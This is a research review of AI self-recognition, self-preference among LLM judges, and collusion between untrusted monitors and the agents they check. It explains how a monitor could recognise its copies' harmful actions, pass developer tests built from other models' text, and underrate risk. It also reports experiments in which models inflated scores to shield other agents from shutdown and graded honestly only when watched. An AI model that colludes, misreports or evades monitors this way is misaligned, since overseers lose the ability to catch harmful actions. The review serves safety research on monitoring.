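How well a monitor can tell its own text from others' depends on who wrote the others. Suppose a developer tests a Claude monitor by planting 50 harmful actions, and the monitor doesn't report any action it takes to be Claude's. If GPT wrote the actions, the monitor would recognise that nearly all of them weren't Claude's, report them and pass a test it should fail. If Kimi K3 wrote them, the monitor would mistake about 45 for Claude's, leave those unreported and fail. An older Claude model would probably be an even better source of test actions. Recognising its model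 family's text is therefore enough for a monitor to defeat tests built from another laboratory's distinctive text, but not tests built from its own family's text or a close imitation. These rates come from stories, news articles and op-eds, and recognition is probably less reliable on commands and short code changes.

A monitor with hidden aims might want to protect only exact copies of itself, since an older Claude model may not share those aims. The result of one in 1,792 suggests that it could rarely recognise exact copies from style alone, but it may not need to. If it is told in its instructions which version is acting as the agent, it only has to decide whether a given action is the agent's or a planted one. Recognising the family's style is enough for that when the planted actions come from outside the family.

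A monitor might also tell planted text from its own by quality rather than style. St. Amand and colleagues point out that developers typically use weaker models to write planted content. Recognition is also easy to teach. When they trained three open models on a few hundred labelled examples, the models generally got better at recognising their own text, including in formats not used in training. A developer who finds that one version of a model cannot recognise its own text would therefore still need to test the next version.

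## Self-preference: does recognising a text make a judge favour it?

A judge that recognises its own answer could still compare it fairly with another model's. A judge shows self-preference when it chooses its own output, which is harmful when the other output is objectively better. Estimates of self-preference range from none to very large. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare the judge's choices with different baselines.

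### Other reasons for a judge to pick its own answer

Suppose a judge compares its own solution to a maths problem with another model's, and picks its own. Recognition may have nothing to do with it, because there are at least four other explanations:

- The judge's solution is better, so the verdict is right.
- The judge's solution is more predictable to the judge, which gives higher scores to any text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it.
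- The solution states what the judge believes. A model that makes a mistake when it solves a problem will often make the same mistake when it checks a solution, and will then accept its own wrong answer.
- Models like model-written text in general. If a person wrote the other solution, the judge might have picked any model's solution over it.

The last three are biases, but they need different remedies. Hiding the author won't stop a judge from repeating its own mistake when it grades, and a preference shared by all models will remain even if the judge comes from another laboratory.

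### From recognition to favour

The claim that recognition causes harmful self-preference rests on four premises:

1. The judge can recognise its own text.
2. It does so even when the prompt only asks which answer is better.
3. It gives extra credit to text that it takes for its own.
4. The extra credit is enough to make it prefer a worse answer.

The objection to the first premise is that most models recognise their own text only weakly when they can't use its quality as a clue. This applies less to the best models of late 2026, which almost never confuse prose written by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models.

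The second premise is harder to test, because most recognition experiments ask the model who wrote a text. A model that can identify its own writing when asked may not do so when it is only asked to judge the text.

A model might be harder on its own work, which would count against the third premise. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) point out in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* that developers train models to be nice to users, which could make the models play down their own merits.

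The objection to the fourth is that a little extra credit changes the verdict only when the two answers are close, and a wrong verdict usually does the least harm in those cases.

### The summarisation experiments

Panickssery and colleagues were the first to link recognition and preference experimentally. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which come with human-written summaries. They also had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise every article, and matched the punctuation and capitalisation of these summaries to the human ones.

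Each model then saw two summaries of an article, one of them its own. One prompt asked which summary it had written, and another asked which it preferred. The score for each question is the average probability that the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 is chance. Panickssery and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Without this step the scores would be unreliable, because swapping the order reversed the preferences of GPT-4 in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

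GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of the other models and people with 73.5% accuracy, and it also preferred its own. The other two models were close to chance on both recognition and preference. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries, using 500 articles from one collection, and tested it on articles it had not seen. For comparison, they trained other copies on tasks unrelated to authorship, such as picking the summary with more vowels.

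| Model | XSUM, recognition | XSUM, preference | CNN, recognition | CNN, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 trained to recognise itself (XSUM) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 trained to recognise itself (CNN) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3.5 trained to pick more vowels (CNN) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

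Training GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries made it prefer them, although nothing in the training was about quality. The effect also appeared when the model was trained on one collection and tested on the other. Across all the trained versions, preference increased linearly with recognition.

Panickssery and colleagues considered the possibility of reverse causation, in which the model recognises its summaries because they are better. They found that judges did not systematically favour the trained models' summaries over those of the original models. Copies trained on unrelated tasks also showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference, which they take as evidence that the training procedure did not create the link.

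That last result has another possible explanation. The straight line may show only that these models answer the two questions in the same way. Training a model to pick the summary with more vowels teaches it nothing about authorship, yet both of that model's scores on CNN articles fell to about 0.18. It may have kept picking the summary with more vowels whichever question it got, since the two prompts are very similar and both ask for only "1" or "2". The results for Llama 2 are also hard to interpret. Panickssery and colleagues report over 90% accuracy for it after training, but their table gives it a recognition score of 0.45 on XSUM after training on 500 XSUM articles.

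The experiments also had no independent measure of which summary was better, as the researchers acknowledge, but they offer indirect evidence. If two models judged by the same standard, the shares they gave to their own summaries would add up to 1, but the sum was higher for every pair. At least one model in each pair therefore overrated its own summaries, though not necessarily because it recognised them.

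### Preference for predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared judges with people. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, in which people had voted on two models' answers, and had eight of the models judge pairs that included their own answers. Their measure of bias is

$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{people chose the judge's answer}) - P(\text{agree} \mid \text{people chose the other answer})$$

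where "agree" means that the judge made the same choice as the people. GPT-4 agreed in 94.5% of cases when people had chosen its own answer, and in 42.5% when they had chosen the other one, so its bias was 0.52. This was the highest of the eight, and three of the models had a negative bias.

Some of GPT-4's 0.52 may come from pairs in which the two answers were nearly equal, since even an unbiased judge makes more mistakes on those. People had preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, and when such a strong model loses, it probably loses narrowly.

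To find the cause of self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues calculated how much more predictable one answer was to the judge than the other. Most of the judges favoured the more predictable answer, and four of the six open models did so more strongly than people did. It made little difference whether the judge had written one of the answers. Since a model's own text is usually more predictable to it, they conclude that self-preference is mainly a preference for familiar text. If so, a judge doesn't need to recognise its own text to favour it. This would fit Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that a text's perplexity (how unpredictable it is to the model) hardly affects whether the model claims it as its own.

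This explanation has two weaknesses. First, Wataoka and colleagues could not test it on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found the same preference for predictable text, but had no human votes on those models' own answers. Second, a preference for predictable text is apparently not enough to produce self-preference. In their data, the open model oasst-pythia-12b favoured predictable text more than people did, and its own answers were more predictable to it on average, yet it slightly undervalued them.

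### Questions with known answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where a program can check which answer is right. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers define the harmful self-preference propensity as

$$\text{HSPP} = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one}}{\text{pairs where its own answer is wrong and the other is right}}$$

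and average it over the seven opponents. They also calculate a legitimate share. Of the pairs in which exactly one answer was right and the judge picked its own, this is the share in which its own was the right one.

On the maths problems, Qwen2.5 72B had a legitimate share of 97% but a harmful propensity of 86%. The two figures are compatible because the model is rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is right in 95 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in all 95. If it also picks its own answer in four of the other five, 95 of those 99 choices are legitimate, or 96%. Stronger models generally had a higher legitimate share and a higher harmful propensity, as they made fewer mistakes but were more likely to favour their own answer when it was wrong.

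Much of that 86% could arise without the model recognising its own text. If it got a problem wrong when answering, it will probably get it wrong again when judging, and would then accept the same wrong answer from any model.

Because open-ended questions have no answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured quality by the combined verdicts of three other models, which agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs. It measured bias as the rate at which a judge chose its own answers minus the rate at which the three models chose them. In one comparison, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, and its opponent, Llama 3.1 70B, chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The three models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly undervalued its own answers even though it chose them more often than Llama did.

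Chen, Wang and colleagues found less bias in larger models. Their measure covers all questions, while the harmful propensity covers only those the judge got wrong, which could explain why their finding seems to contradict the study of questions with known answers. Small models can also get a high bias score without any self-preference. Qwen2.5 0.5B had a bias of 41.7 points when judging its own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answers half the time, so its bias would be 42 points if the three models picked those answers only 8% of the time.

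Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, also used third-party judges to adjust for quality, and found that self-bias varied between models.

### Swapping one wrong answer for another

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for judges that are merely confused. If a judge couldn't answer a question, it may be unable to judge the answers either, and may vote for its own wrong answer by accident. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how the vote changed:

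$$\Delta(x) = P(\text{judge's own wrong answer wins}) - P(\text{third model's wrong answer wins})$$

Here $x$ is the question, and each $P$ is the probability that the judge votes for that wrong answer over the same right answer. If the judge votes for its own wrong answer with probability 0.60 and for the third model's with probability 0.55, at most 0.05 of the 0.60 can be due to self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues average the difference over all the questions the judge got wrong. On open-ended tasks, they count an answer as wrong if other models judged it inferior.

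They applied this control to the data and methods of four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues and both studies led by researchers named Chen. The table gives some of the resulting probabilities, in percent. The column for other models' wrong answers can be calculated from the other two.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for other models' wrong answers | Difference |
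|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3 | 28.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reading comprehension | 30.0 | 36.5 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5 | 41.1 | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Open-ended instructions | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended instructions | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |

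Most of Llama 4 Scout's apparent self-preference disappeared, and the two smaller models on the same task were less likely to vote for their own wrong answers than for other models'. Qwen2.5 0.5B voted as if at random. But Gemma 2 9B was more than twice as likely to vote for its own inferior answer as for another model's, and a large difference also remained for some of the biggest models.

Roytburg and colleagues summarise the effect of the control with the figure 89.6%, which they describe in two incompatible ways. In the introduction they attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, but in the abstract they write that the results that remain statistically significant cover 89.6% of it. Their results table supports the introduction. Self-preference falls by an average of 89.6% over 50 combinations of judge and task, or 93.5% when the four omitted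 results for GPT models on news summaries are included. The 28 of 54 results that remain significant make up only a little over half of the original self-preference.

The average also includes falls of more than 100%, where the judge voted for its own wrong answer less often than for others'. Counting each of these as 100% lowers the average over the 50 results from 89.6% to 85%. The fall also varied between judges. It was 63% for Qwen2.5 72B on maths, although that result rests on only 20 wrong answers.

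Part of the difference could still come from which answers the judge treats as correct, because two models can give different wrong answers and the judge may accept only its own. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only other models' responses that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over maths, factual questions and code, the difference was 13 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 12 for Qwen2.5 32B and 8 for Qwen2.5 72B. It was zero or negative for the other eight judges. These three models therefore favoured something in their own responses besides the final answer, which could be the reasoning, the predictability of the wording or a style they recognised.

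On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 was about 20 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. The comparison may be unfair because the other summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose inferior summaries may still have been better than GPT-4's.

### A shared taste for model-written text

In a 2025 experiment on "AI–AI bias", Laurito and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, choose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. The models chose the model-written product descriptions 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. If each model had judged only its own text, this result could easily have looked like self-preference.

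Because the same five models wrote and chose, Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, could test whether each one had an extra preference for its own descriptions. The reanalysis splits the share $y_{ij}$ of cases in which model $j$ chose model $i$'s text over the human text into several parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i = j] + e_{ij}$$

The overall average is $\mu$. The term $a_i$ is how much all the models favour model $i$'s text, $b_j$ is how much model $j$ favours model-written text in general, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The own-model premium, $\gamma$, applies only when a model judges its own text. GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions very often, but every other model also chose GPT-4's descriptions, at rates from 77% to 95%. In the formula, that popularity counts towards $a_i$, not $\gamma$.

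The premium was +0.013 for products, −0.010 for papers, +0.054 for films and +0.019 for all three combined. To see whether chance could produce a combined premium this large, Żatuchin shuffled which model counted as the author's own, in all 120 possible ways. In 17 of them, the combined premium was at least as large as the real one, so $p = 0.14$. The 95% interval for the real combined premium runs from −0.008 to 0.046.

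The study had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 0.05 in the combined data, and an 80% chance of detecting one of 0.034. It could easily have missed a premium of one or two percentage points. For films alone, it had only a 42% chance of detecting even a premium of 0.05. The models are all from 2024 or earlier, and they never had to choose between their own text and another model's, which is what a judge in a benchmark does. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest.

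Żatuchin applied the same method to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues and found a much larger premium of 0.148. Four models had answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model, and they relied more on passages they had written themselves. But a model's own passage also restates what the model already believes, so this experiment cannot separate authorship from belief. The models also relied more on passages by other models of their own family, by about the same amount.

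Other experiments have found that judges favour models from their own family even when no judge sees its own work. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues tested four families of open models. According to Żatuchin, they found that judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points after adjusting for how good each family's answers were. A developer who replaces a judge with another model from the same family may therefore keep some of the bias.

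### Telling a judge who wrote the text

Researchers can tell the judge which text is its own, so that the test doesn't depend on the judge recognising it. If they sometimes name the wrong text, they can separate the effect of supposed authorship from the effect of the text itself.

Panickssery and colleagues tried this by labelling each summary with its source. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped labels, so it depended mostly on the label. On CNN/DailyMail, the preference was 0.94 with correct labels and 0.89 with swapped labels, so it depended mostly on the text. The labels did not affect Llama 2's preference on either dataset. Since the labels named the models, GPT-4 may also have been responding to the reputation of those names.

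Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided model names and removed style from the experiment. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. None of the models had written the elements, so the wording could not reveal which model had made a selection. But each model had typical choices, and a simple classifier identified the right model out of ten half the time.

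Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. With all ten judges included, it was 0.18 points, but it was no longer significant when the analysis allowed the bias to differ between judges.

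Chae and colleagues then labelled selections as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Judges scored selections an average of 0.43 points higher when they were labelled "your own", whoever had made them. The true source had no significant effect. All ten judges showed this labelling effect, though they differed in whether they overrated work labelled as their own, underrated work labelled as another model's, or did both. For research proposals, the "your own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

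Lehr and colleagues changed what the judge was told about its own identity instead of the label on the text. They had models match positive and negative words with the names of AI models. When GPT-4o was told nothing about its identity, it showed no preference between GPT and its rivals. When told it was ChatGPT, it matched the names in GPT's favour 94% of the time against Gemini. When told it was Gemini, this fell to 0.2%. Gemini 2.0 Flash also changed its preferences, though less completely. The preference even followed an invented name, "Kingo". These tests used names, not texts, but Lehr and colleagues report similar effects when models assessed job candidates and AI technologies.

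The label experiments are good evidence for the third premise, that a judge favours work it takes for its own. They provide little evidence about the second, because the prompt supplied information the judge would otherwise have to infer from style. When a model revises its own drafts, the prompt often identifies them as the model's own, so a developer could leave that information out as a simple precaution.

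### Steering and training as tests and remedies

Steering means adding a vector to a model's internal activations, or removing one, while the model runs. It could reduce self-preference and help find its cause. A natural choice would be the vector that Ackerman and Panickssery found, which makes a model claim or deny that it wrote a text. If removing this vector stopped a judge from favouring its own answers in comparisons, without otherwise making its verdicts worse, that would be strong evidence that recognition contributes to self-preference. If the judge still favoured its own answers, predictability or belief would be more likely causes.

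Roytburg and several of the same colleagues proposed using steering vectors to reduce self-preference in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025). Their later control for uncertainty shows why it is hard to choose examples for building these vectors, which researchers usually derive by contrasting the activations behind biased and unbiased verdicts. If most votes for a judge's own wrong answer come from confusion, the vector will mostly represent confusion. Steering might then lower the measured bias by making the judge more decisive, without changing any real self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues warn that remedies may target the wrong cause unless researchers first isolate the bias that remains after controlling for uncertainty.

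Training can increase or reduce self-preference. GPT-3.5 came to prefer its own summaries after it learned to recognise them, so a developer who teaches a model to identify its own output should check how it judges afterwards. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. Shared training data makes the models more alike in style, in beliefs and in which text they predict easily, so the result doesn't show which of these causes self-preference. Shared training is also a doubtful remedy. The judge may treat the other model's answers more fairly only because they now resemble its own, and the two models may share more mistakes.

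Having the judge reason at length before giving its verdict is easier than either. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the results were mixed. For Llama 3.3 70B on factual questions, the gap between its votes for its own wrong answers and its votes for others' wrong answers fell from 23 points to 10. For Qwen2.5 14B on maths, the gap rose from −3 to 18. Reasoning may help a judge notice its mistake, but the judge may also repeat the same faulty steps.

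Wataoka and colleagues suggest combining several judges and giving each judge less weight on answers that are unusually predictable to it. This should help if the judges are biased towards different text, but it would not correct a bias they all share, such as the preference for model-written product descriptions over human-written ones.

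## Collusion: when a monitor lets its own model's work pass

Collusion occurs when a checker fails to do its assigned job because of its relation to, or interaction with, the model it checks. If the checker would make the same mistake about the same text from an unrelated author, the mistake is not collusion.

### Three ways to approve bad work

Suppose a judge compares two essays and picks its own, which is worse, because it likes short sentences and dry endings. It would have picked the same essay if a person had written it. This is passive leniency, in which a checker is too generous to a certain kind of text that includes its own. The case is less clear if the judge gives the essay extra credit because it recognises its own work. The mistake then depends on the judge having written the essay, so it meets the definition of collusion, even though the judge isn't trying to achieve anything.

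Now suppose one copy of a model writes a date calculation that goes wrong in leap years, and a second copy approves the code because it also overlooks leap years. The two copies have a shared blind spot. The reviewer would have missed the bug in anyone's code, so hiding the author would not help it catch the bug.

Finally, suppose a monitor reads a command that would send customer records to an outside server. It identifies the command as harmful, concludes that a copy of itself issued it, and gives it a low risk score so that the copy can continue. Only this case needs both recognition, to tell which actions to protect, and a motive to protect them.

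Covert messaging can also lead a monitor to let an agent's work pass. The agent deliberately puts a signal in its output, and the monitor acts on it. This collusion through interaction could happen even between models from different laboratories whose writing styles are nothing alike. Recognition by style needs no message, because the agent's ordinary writing habits appear in the text whether or not it intends them to.

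A developer can find out which problem a monitor has by showing it the same bad work under different apparent authors. A monitor with a blind spot will miss the flaws whoever the author appears to be, while one that goes easy on its own work will miss them more often when it takes the work for its own. The test can't show whether that leniency has a purpose, though.

### What would have to be true

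Self-recognition endangers untrusted monitoring only if several conditions hold. The monitor must recognise its copies' work in the texts that monitors actually read, many of which are short commands and code changes, even when it is asked only to assess risk. It must also have a reason to protect the copy. It must then lower its risk scores enough to let harmful actions through, but not do so in the developer's tests, because the developer would replace a monitor that failed them.

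There is good evidence that models can recognize their own prose, but little that they can recognize their own commands and code. There is less evidence that they use this ability without being asked. Evidence of a motive comes mainly from experiments by Potter and colleagues (2026), in which models inflated other agents' scores to save them from being shut down. Some of those models also graded more honestly when they thought people were watching, and a monitor that did the same could pass a test for collusion. But these findings come from different models and tasks, and a colluding monitor would need to combine all of these behaviors.

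### A simple model of the catch rate

Let $c$ be the share of harmful actions that a monitor catches when it doesn't recognise the author, $s$ the share of its copies' actions that it recognises, and $d$ the drop in its catch rate when it does. It catches unrecognised actions at a rate of $c$ and recognised ones at a rate of $c - d$, so its overall catch rate for its copies is

$$(1 - s)\,c + s\,(c - d) = c - s d$$

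Suppose $c$ is 0.90 and $d$ is 0.30. A monitor that recognises 95% of its copies' actions catches about 0.62 of the harmful ones. If disguising the style lowers recognition to 55%, the catch rate rises to about 0.74, so the monitor catches 120 more of every 1,000 harmful actions. The benefit depends heavily on $d$:

| Drop when recognised ($d$) | Catch rate at $s$ = 0.95 | Catch rate at $s$ = 0.55 | Gain from the disguise |
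|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.881 | 0.889 | 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 0.805 | 0.845 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 0.615 | 0.735 | 0.120 |
| 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.405 | 0.360 |

If rewriting an action before review hides some of the evidence of harm, it also lowers $c$. The disguise then helps only if $c$ falls by less than the gain, which is 0.12 when $d$ is 0.30. When $d$ is 0.02, a fall of even one percentage point in $c$ would outweigh the gain.

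In the same model, tests can overstate the monitor's catch rate. Suppose the developer tests the monitor on harmful actions by other authors, and the monitor mistakes a share $f$ of those actions for its copies' work. The measured catch rate is then $c - fd$, which is $(s - f)\,d$ higher than the rate for harmful actions by its copies. With $f = 0.05$ and the other values as before, the catch rate is 0.885 in the tests and 0.615 for the copies. A disguise that makes $s$ and $f$ equal would close this gap, so the developer would at least know the real catch rate.

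The formula uses averages, which can hide the most important cases. A monitor that protected only the few most damaging actions would have a small $d$ but could still allow great harm.

Developers can estimate $c$ with ordinary tests. They can estimate $s$ by asking the monitor to identify a text's author, although it might deliberately answer wrongly. We know the least about $d$. For a model with hidden aims, $d$ could be anything up to $c$, and the model would have a reason to keep it low whenever it suspected a test.

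### Recognition after the names are gone

A developer might try to lower $s$ by leaving the writer's name out of the monitor's prompt. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, tested how well this hides the writer's identity. The texts came from TRUST, a system in which several language models assess political statements and see one another's assessments. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed 55 statements five times, with the same instructions. Dietrich removed the models' names and added a fifth class, "unknown", with texts by two open models.

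A small classifier with 220 million parameters learned to tell the five classes apart almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.99 on statements not seen in training and 0.98 on a separate set of 24 new statements. About 440 training texts were enough to reach an F1 score of 0.98. Some fingerprints are easy to see. GPT-5.2, for example, repeatedly used the phrase "not verifiable as stated".

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did well without any examples, correctly naming the model that wrote an analysis 70% of the time when given a list of the four commercial models. Dietrich compares this with a chance level of 20%, but chance with four options is 25%. Llama 3.3 70B was right about 24% of the time on a smaller sample, which is no better than chance. With 40 labelled examples in the prompt, Claude's accuracy rose to 99.6%.

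Dietrich takes Claude's results as tentative evidence of self-recognition, because Claude identified 79% of its own texts but only 62% of GPT's and 44% of Mistral's. However, it also identified 97% of Gemini's, and if special access to its own style explained the pattern, it should have done best on its own texts. A simpler explanation is that some models have more distinctive styles than others, and that Claude is better than Llama at recognizing style in general.

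Claude can pick out most of its own texts, and how it does so makes little difference for a monitor. Its F1 score for those texts, 0.76, implies that it also claimed about 9% of the other three models' texts as its own. With $s = 0.79$, $f = 0.09$, and $c$ and $d$ as in the example above, a monitor would catch 87% of harmful actions in tests and 66% of those by its copies. However, the analyses were prose on a narrow set of topics, and Claude was given a list of candidates and explicitly asked about authorship.

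Dietrich's experiment did not measure whether recognition changes a verdict, but a companion study, *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026), tested the effect of showing the models' names. Three models scored each statement, and if they disagreed, each saw the others' scores and reasoning and could revise its own. The study measured how far each model moved towards the others on a scale from −2 to +2. On average the models moved by between 0.2 and 0.7 points, and showing the names instead of hiding them changed this by between −0.03 and +0.09. None of these differences was statistically significant.

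Removing names therefore leaves a text's author easy to identify, but in this system the author's identity may have mattered little anyway. Dietrich also concludes that mixed groups of models resist identity bias better than groups made up of one model, but the differences are just as small, so this conclusion needs a larger study.

### How lenient monitors are towards their own actions

The closest measurements of $d$ come from the test by Khullar and colleagues described earlier. The test shows a model the same action either in a new conversation or as its own output. They had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions in four coding and tool-use settings.

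In one setting, GPT-5 rated patches it had written for real software problems, and automated tests determined which patches worked. In a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in GPT-5's previous turn, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same response. Both drops occurred mainly because GPT-5 rated broken patches higher. It had given those same patches low ratings in a new conversation, so a blind spot shared by the writer and the rater can't explain the higher ratings.

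Some individual changes were much larger. In one setting, a monitor became five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code was presented as its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document. Changes in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

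For a fivefold increase, $d$ depends on how often the monitor normally approves insecure patches. If its approval rate rises from 2% to 10%, $d$ is 0.08, but if it rises from 15% to 75%, $d$ is 0.60.

The leniency was usually strongest when the model really had written the action. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, kept an AUC of 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when the prompt presented them as Claude's own. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way. There were exceptions, including a set of computer-use scenarios in which models were more lenient toward actions that none of them had taken. Still, given the general pattern, a developer who tests a monitor on other models' work will often miss this leniency.

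However, recognition alone was not enough to produce leniency. In a post about the study, Khullar and colleagues report "minimal systematic leniency" towards a model's own work when it appeared in a new conversation without any sign of who wrote it. Telling the model that it had written the action changed the average rating by at most about half a point out of 10. Untrusted monitoring normally uses a new conversation, so $d$ is probably small for ordinary models in that set-up. The larger drops apply to a cheaper design, in which the developer asks the agent itself whether what it just did was safe.

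Anthropic ran a similar test with labels, measuring whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the company's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the difference as under 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for the older Haiku 4.5. If a monitor's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 10, a shift of 0.2 would move 2% of actions across any threshold, so $d$ would be about 0.02 and disguising the author would hardly be worth the effort.

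None of these experiments involved a model that was trying to protect its copies. Khullar and colleagues describe the result as a collusion-like failure in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. A monitor without hidden aims can therefore still let its own harmful actions through, so leniency is not proof of hidden aims.

### A reason to protect another agent

Potter and colleagues looked for such a motive. They gave critic models routine jobs whose results decided whether another agent would be shut down. In one, the critic scored 20 of the agent's outputs, which were bad enough to fail. In another, it graded a year of financial results. An honest grade in either job would have led to a shutdown, and the critics sometimes gave higher scores than the work deserved. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune, in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026),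 that the prompt never mentioned protecting the agent. The critics learned about the agent from documents they found while working.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* independently repeated the experiments with five of the original models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models again biased their evaluations in the other agent's favour, and more so when the records described it as a trusted partner. This confirms the direction of the effect but not its size, since results for GPT-5.2 and Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

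In 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning noted the conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead. This figure is approximate because another language model classified the transcripts. The behavior is much closer to a monitor passing a command it has recognized as harmful than to a judge favoring text in its own style.

The experiments are still weak evidence for collusion through self-recognition, because the critics didn't need to recognise the other agent. They learned about it and their history with it from files, prompts or stored memories. The replication also replaced the agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. In the four models tested, protection for the person did not differ significantly from protection for the AI. The cause could be sympathy for whoever stands to lose rather than loyalty among AI systems, but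 the replication did not investigate this.

If sympathy is the cause, hiding the author's style would not help, because the monitor would also protect agents built on other models. The monitor's prompt could instead omit what happens to the agent after a high score, which might help more.

### A monitor from another family

A developer can use a monitor from another laboratory instead of disguising the agent's style. That monitor would not be checking a copy of itself, although distillation can give models from different laboratories a similar style. The main doubt is whether models from different families detect different things.

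In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Part of this agreement probably arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only 2 percentage points on these questions, and by 7 on a larger set with 349 models. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when from different companies.

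Shared errors can look like favouritism. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers by the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B to be correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The researchers measured similarity from multiple-choice answers, which have almost no style to recognise, so shared beliefs could explain the higher scores without any recognition.

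Newer models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better of two responses to each of 400 prompts with known preferences, and measured how strongly the judges' errors correlated. The average correlation was 0.40 among three Gemini models, 0.42 among leading models from different providers, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one.

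Low correlation is less useful than it sounds if the second model is weak. If two judges have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1 (1 - p_1)\, p_2 (1 - p_2)}$$

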